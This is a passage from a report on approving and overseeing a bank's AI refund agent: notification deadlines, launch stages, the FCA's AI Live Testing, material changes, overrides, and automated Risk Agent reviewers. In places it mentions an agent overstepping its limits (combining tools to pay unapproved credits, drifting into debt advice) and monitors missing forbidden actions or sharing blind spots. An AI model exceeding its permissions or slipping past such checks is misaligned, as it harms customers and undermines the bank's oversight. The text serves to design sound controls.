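The GDPR also requires the bank to tell affected people about a breach without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. US banking guidance calls for notice to customers as soon as possible if someone has misused their sensitive information, or if misuse is reasonably possible. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, though this duty probably won't cover the refund agent. Morrison Foerster points out that contracts can require further notices.

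The deadlines run from different events, so the incident record needs to show when staff discovered the problem, when they understood it and when they classified it. If staff discover at 6 p.m. on Friday that the agent has emailed one customer's transactions to another, the GDPR's 72 hours include the weekend, so the bank can't wait until its privacy lawyer returns on Monday to start investigating. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches, so the legal team should check the current text.

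Many of the agent's failures won't trigger any of these duties. If it overpays customers by $30,000 without exposing data or disrupting the bank's services, the bank may have no report due within hours. Someone still has to decide whether a duty applies, so at levels 3 and 4 the legal team should be called at the same time as the person who decides about the agent. If the legal team hears of the incident only after the engineers have fixed it, the shortest deadlines will already have passed.

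## The approval decision: conditions, changes and withdrawal

Once the evidence file is complete, the people who sign can choose between four outcomes:

- Refuse. The agent stays out of use because it would break the law or because the residual risk is more than the bank will bear. If reviewers send the file back for more evidence, the bank should record that as a refusal with reasons, so that the owner can't quietly try a different reviewer.
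- Approve with conditions. The agent may go live if the owner does certain things, such as staffing the queue of held refunds on Sundays.
- Approve for a limited launch. The agent may handle a small share of requests for a fixed time. Going further needs another decision.
- Approve in full. The agent may handle all the requests within its stated purpose and limits.

A condition works best if the owner has to meet it before launch. After launch the owner has less reason to hurry, so any later deadline needs a consequence that takes effect automatically. For example, if nobody staffs the Sunday queue by March 1, the access system could switch the agent off every Saturday night.

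### What the record says

Suppose the bank approves the refund agent for a limited launch on February 1. The record might contain the following:

| Entry | For the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| What the bank approved | The agent with its five tools and the exact versions of its model, instructions and refund policy |
| Decision | Limited launch, with 5 percent of requests |
| Limits | $500 per customer in 30 days and $12,000 a day in total, unless staff approve more |
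| Residual risk | About $41 a day in wrong refunds, and up to $12,000 on the worst day |
| Accepted by | The head of customer service and a senior executive, both by name |
| Condition | Staff on the approval queue every day, starting before launch |
| Reservation | Security has tested few messages written by customers' own agents |
| Expiry | April 30 |
| Grounds for withdrawal | More than 20 wrong refunds in the first 3,000 cases, or one customer's data sent to another |

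The $41 is 5 percent of the combined daily losses the bank expects at full volume from refunds nobody reviews ($400) and errors that approvers miss ($420). The reservation is there because a reviewer can sign and still have doubts. If customers' agents later cause trouble, the bank will know that security raised the problem and the signers went ahead anyway.

Withdrawing an approval ends the acceptance of the risk, so the agent needs a new sign-off before it can return. A suspended agent can return under the same sign-off once someone with authority is satisfied that the fault is gone. Withdrawal is the right response when events show that the reasons for the approval were wrong, not just that something broke.

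The expiry date should also take effect automatically. Otherwise, an agent whose approval lapses on April 30 could still use the payment tool on May 1. The access system can remove the permission at the end of April 30, after warning the owner a month earlier so that customers aren't left waiting.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The bank can release the refund agent in four stages:

| Stage | Cases a day | Most it could pay in a day at $500 a case | Reason to move on |
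| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running | 2,000, with staff paying | $0 | The agent is wrong no more often than staff |
| 5 percent | 100 | $50,000 | At most 20 wrong refunds in 3,000 cases, and no data leaks |
| 25 percent | 500 | $250,000 | Error rates hold, and staff keep up with the queue |
| All requests | 2,000 | $1 million | None, but regular reviews continue |

If the agent and staff disagree on 4 percent of cases during shadow running, a second employee can judge those 80 cases a day without knowing which decision came from the agent. Staff will be wrong in some of them, so the bank also gets a human error rate to compare with the agent's, although neither rate will include cases where both make the same mistake.

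At 5 percent of traffic, the agent handles 100 cases a day. Thirty days without a failure would give 3,000 clean cases, which by the rule of three limits the failure rate to about 0.1 percent, or two cases a day at full volume. Requiring a month without failures is a reasonable first test for data leaks but a bad one for wrong refunds. The bank has already accepted that 0.5 percent of requests will end in a wrong refund, so it should expect about 15 in 3,000 cases, and finding none would suggest that errors were being missed. If the limit is 20 wrong refunds, an agent with a 0.5 percent error rate has about a 92 percent chance of passing, while one with a 1 percent error rate usually fails.

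These figures depend on staff checking every case. At 5 percent of traffic, checking 100 cases a day at three minutes each takes five hours, which is manageable. At 25 percent, checking every case would take 25 hours a day, so the bank has to switch to samples. The 5 percent stage is therefore its best chance to find errors that nobody complains about.

The software should choose customers at random and send all of a chosen customer's requests to the agent. If staff picked easy cases for the agent, the bank would learn little about how it handles the rest. If the software picked individual requests instead, a customer's second claim might go to a clerk, and the bank would learn less about split refunds or about notes the agent left in its memory.

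Alarm thresholds have to be lower when traffic is lower. Refunds could never reach the bank's usual threshold of $10,000 an hour at this stage, because about four requests an hour can produce at most about $2,100. An hourly threshold of three times the normal total would be $500, which one legitimate refund could reach. A daily threshold works better, and the $12,000 in the record is three times the normal daily total of $4,000.

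A small launch provides limited evidence. The approval queue gets a twentieth of its eventual work, and fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that most customers never use. Showing that data leaks happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests would take 300 days without a leak at 5 percent of traffic, compared with 15 at full volume. At some point the bank has to expand before it has all the evidence it would like, and rely on limits that hold whatever the model does. Before the first stage begins, the signers should set the criteria for expanding, staying at the current stage and returning to an earlier one. Otherwise the pilot may continue simply because nobody wants to decide.

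### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The UK regulator, the FCA, has a program for firms at this point. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, describes its aim in *AI Live Testing* as getting firms past "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept never becomes a working service. The first group, which joined in October 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, for a second group that would start testing in April 2026. Their uses include agentic payments, the use closest to the refund agent.

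The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides participation into three phases. In the first, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, who oversees it and what could go wrong. In the second, they examine the firm's plans for tests, guardrails and monitoring, focusing on how well these address the risks they have identified. In the third, the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the risks and metrics from the second phase. Advai, a company that tests AI systems, gives technical support, and the firm and the FCA evaluate the findings together.

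The FCA can suspend a firm's participation in the program at any time. It does not offer certification or an audit, so a participating bank still needs its own sign-off. But it may offer individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement where appropriate, and a bank can't get this help by running a pilot alone.

So far the program has produced little evidence that outsiders can use. The FCA had planned to publish an evaluation in late 2026 but later moved this to the first quarter of 2027. Its October page of good and poor practice reports weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a media alert carried in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). The page draws only partly on the program, so these findings can't be credited to live testing alone.

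Even good results from the evaluation would not show how a typical bank would manage. The FCA admits only firms that have a mature proof of concept, have identified its risks and have done some testing, and it then helps them.

The FCA's choice of what to test is already useful. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of AI can be understood only in the context of a specific use, so the program examines the model together with its context, governance, human involvement, evaluation methods, and controls on inputs and outputs. A change to any of these could make earlier test results outdated.

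### What counts as a material change

A material change is a change to the model, tools, data, instructions or use that is large enough to reopen the sign-off. The FCA's terms link a firm's participation to one use of AI and require the firm to discuss any material change to that use. They don't define how large a change must be to count as material, so the bank needs its own rule.

One workable rule compares each change with the approval record. If the change could make an entry in the record false, such as a limit, the purpose or the accepted loss, the signers have to decide again. If the record would still be true but some of the evidence behind it no longer applies, the bank repeats that part of the evidence, and the signers decide again only if the results are worse. Any other change goes in a log. The size of the change in the software is a poor guide, as some hard cases show:

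| Change | What still holds | What the bank reopens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier updates the model without notice | Payment limits and permissions | Every test of the agent's behavior, and the estimate of losses |
| A new tool reads branch opening hours | Nearly everything | The permission list |
| A new tool grants $20 credits | Tests of the old tools taken singly | The argument for the refund limit, the security tests, the risk tier and the acceptance of risk |
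| An edit to the prompt corrects a phone number | Everything | Nothing, if the routine tests pass |
| An edit to the prompt tells the agent to ask for fewer receipts | Payment limits | The error rate and the fraud tests |
| Customers start asking for advice on debts | Tests on refund requests | The statement of purpose, with legal and compliance |

The supplier's update is the hardest to handle because the bank may not know about it. Before live testing began, firms raised the lack of transparency in outside suppliers' models as an issue, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. The contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice before changing it. The bank can also run the same 200 test cases every night and compare the decisions with those of the approved version.

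Comparing decisions works much better than counting errors, because even a doubled error rate is hard to spot in 200 cases. Suppose the approved version normally decides 3 percent of the cases differently from one night to the next, and the new version decides 10 percent differently. The bank would see about 20 changed decisions instead of six. An alarm triggered by more than 13 changes would catch this on the first night about 94 percent of the time. Until the new version passes its tests, the agent should go back to handling 5 percent of traffic, or only recommend refunds to staff.

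When an agent gets a new tool, the signers should check what it can do in combination with the old ones. The $20 credit is small, but unless engineers connect it to the limit check, the agent could pay a $500 refund and add credits without anyone's approval.

The bank's engineers may edit the prompt several times a week, and a full review each time would stop them from fixing mistakes. Every edit can go through automatic tests, while only edits that affect who gets a refund, what proof the agent requires or when a person steps in go to the risk team. Even a one-word edit, such as replacing "must ask for a receipt" with "may ask for a receipt", could change hundreds of decisions.

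Customers can start using the agent for something new without anyone at the bank changing it, so no engineer will file a change request. If 2 percent of customers start asking what to do about a letter from a debt collector, the agent is giving 40 people a day advice outside its purpose. Staff can find such uses by sorting a sample of requests by topic each month. The bank can then either have the agent pass these questions to a person or reopen the sign-off and test the agent on them. If it does neither, it has in effect approved the agent to give debt advice without testing whether it does so well.

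### Who can say no

The risk officer's power to reject the refund agent provides little protection if the officer reports to the head of customer service or shares a bonus that depends on the launch.

Bain recommends AI councils, in which risk and business leaders together choose which uses of AI to pursue. It also complains that some people in control functions see themselves as protectors instead of advisers because they think their role requires independence. A council can stop bad ideas before anyone spends money on them. But a risk officer who helped choose the refund agent should let a colleague sign off on it, just as a risk partner who helps design an agent should.

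Whether an executive should be able to overrule a refusal depends on the reason for it. Suppose the agent makes 24 wrong refunds in its first 3,000 cases, and the risk officer refuses to let it expand. At full volume, that rate would cost about $640 a day instead of the $400 the bank expected. A senior executive with authority over losses of that size may reasonably decide that the service is worth the loss. But if compliance refuses because customers have no way to exercise their legal right to contest a decision, no executive can accept the breach on the bank's behalf.

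An executive who overrules a reviewer should sign a statement of the reasons, and the reviewer's objection should stay in the record unchanged. The risk committee should see both. Writing the statement takes an executive with a good reason a few minutes, and the requirement makes it harder to get approval through a private phone call.

The bank should also keep a register of exceptions, meaning cases where it let an agent run without meeting one of the bank's rules. Each entry should include the rule, the reason, the person who allowed the exception, any temporary safeguard and an end date. For example, if the refund agent launches before the Sunday queue has staff, the bank might allow an exception for six weeks and keep the agent off on Sundays. The committee should review the number and age of the exceptions. If the bank has renewed the same exception four times, it should either enforce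 the rule or change it.

A low number of refusals doesn't prove that the reviewers are weak, since owners may drop poor projects before seeking approval. It is more worrying if reviewers also impose hardly any conditions, or if executives overrule most of the refusals.

Internal audit checks the process later. Auditors can compare the running agent with the one in the record, and look for signatures dated before the tests, missed conditions and unrecorded overrides. Even if they examine 20 of the bank's 200 approvals and find nothing wrong, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be faulty. Software can check every agent for an expired approval or the wrong model version, so auditors can focus on whether the reasoning in their sample was sound.

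### Should software agents do the reviewing?

If an average review takes 40 hours across all the teams, reviewing two hundred agents would take 8,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. Ten thousand agents would need about 235 people. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* argues that companies that want thousands or tens of thousands of agents must automate much of this work, or governance will become the main bottleneck. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it would gain if banks accepted this argument.

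Its proposal centers on a "Specification", a structured record of each agent's purpose, technology, data, risks, controls and approvals. A "Guidance Agent" helps the owner fill it in, and "Control Design Agents" propose safeguards. Second-line "Risk Agents" then read the Specification, assess the risk before and after controls, and decide most cases, passing exceptional ones to human reviewers. Software blocks the release of any agent that lacks an approval. People remain accountable for the Risk Agents' decisions. They also still judge very high-risk uses and, for now, provide independent assurance.

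Agents would also inherit approvals from the platforms they run on. If the bank has already examined the platform that gives its agents their identities, logs and payment limits, reviewers of the next agent don't need to examine it again. This probably improves the review of the platform, which can get weeks of attention instead of hours, but a flaw in that one review affects every agent on the platform. Reviewers also still have to judge each new agent's purpose. The platform can enforce a $500 payment limit for any agent, but somebody has to decide whether $500 is right for this one. If the platform's approval lapses, the bank has to reopen the sign-off of every agent that relied on it.

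The main objection to Risk Agents is that they weaken independent challenge. Under the old US guidance, challenge depended on a reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. Software has no bonus at stake, and a release gate would give its refusals considerable influence, but its independence is more doubtful. In Deloitte's design, the Guidance Agent collects the information each Risk Agent requires into a list for the owner to fill in. This should produce complete files, but owners also learn what the reviewer looks for. If the agents that write, improve and judge the file all run on one model, they may miss the same problems.

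Deloitte suggests that a Specification is good enough when human reviewers can decide from it alone. That is a fair test of a document, but some of the most important facts about an agent aren't in its documents. Reviewers find them by comparing the design with the agent's actual permissions, or by asking who is on duty on Sundays. A Risk Agent that reads only what the owner submitted would miss permissions that engineers had granted by accident, so it should at least read the access system directly.

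Evidence on either side is thin. Deloitte reports no measured results. Bain says an online bank sharply reduced noncompliant messages to customers after giving staff quick compliance training and cheat sheets. This supports helping people more than replacing them, but it is a single anecdote from another consultancy. Results from narrower tasks are mixed. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did, so software can beat people at repetitive checks. Huang's monitor caught most of the failures it was trained to find but none of the forbidden restorations, so a reviewer built from past cases may miss a new kind of problem. Neither experiment tested whether software can judge if an agent should go live.

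A bank could test that itself with old evidence files. It could plant a serious flaw in each of 60 files, add sound files to measure needless escalations, and give the full set to the Risk Agent and to human reviewers separately. If the Risk Agent caught all 60 flaws, its miss rate on flaws of that kind would probably be below 5 percent.

Until someone publishes such results, automation is easiest to justify for low-tier agents and for repeating checks after small changes. Deloitte would put the Risk Agents through the same approval process, and they belong in the high tier. A Risk Agent that wrongly cleared 2 percent of 10,000 agents would let 200 bad ones into use. People should therefore re-examine a random sample of its approvals without seeing its reasoning first. The refund agent can lose $1 million in a day, so its sign-off should stay with people who can question the head of customer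 service and refuse approval.
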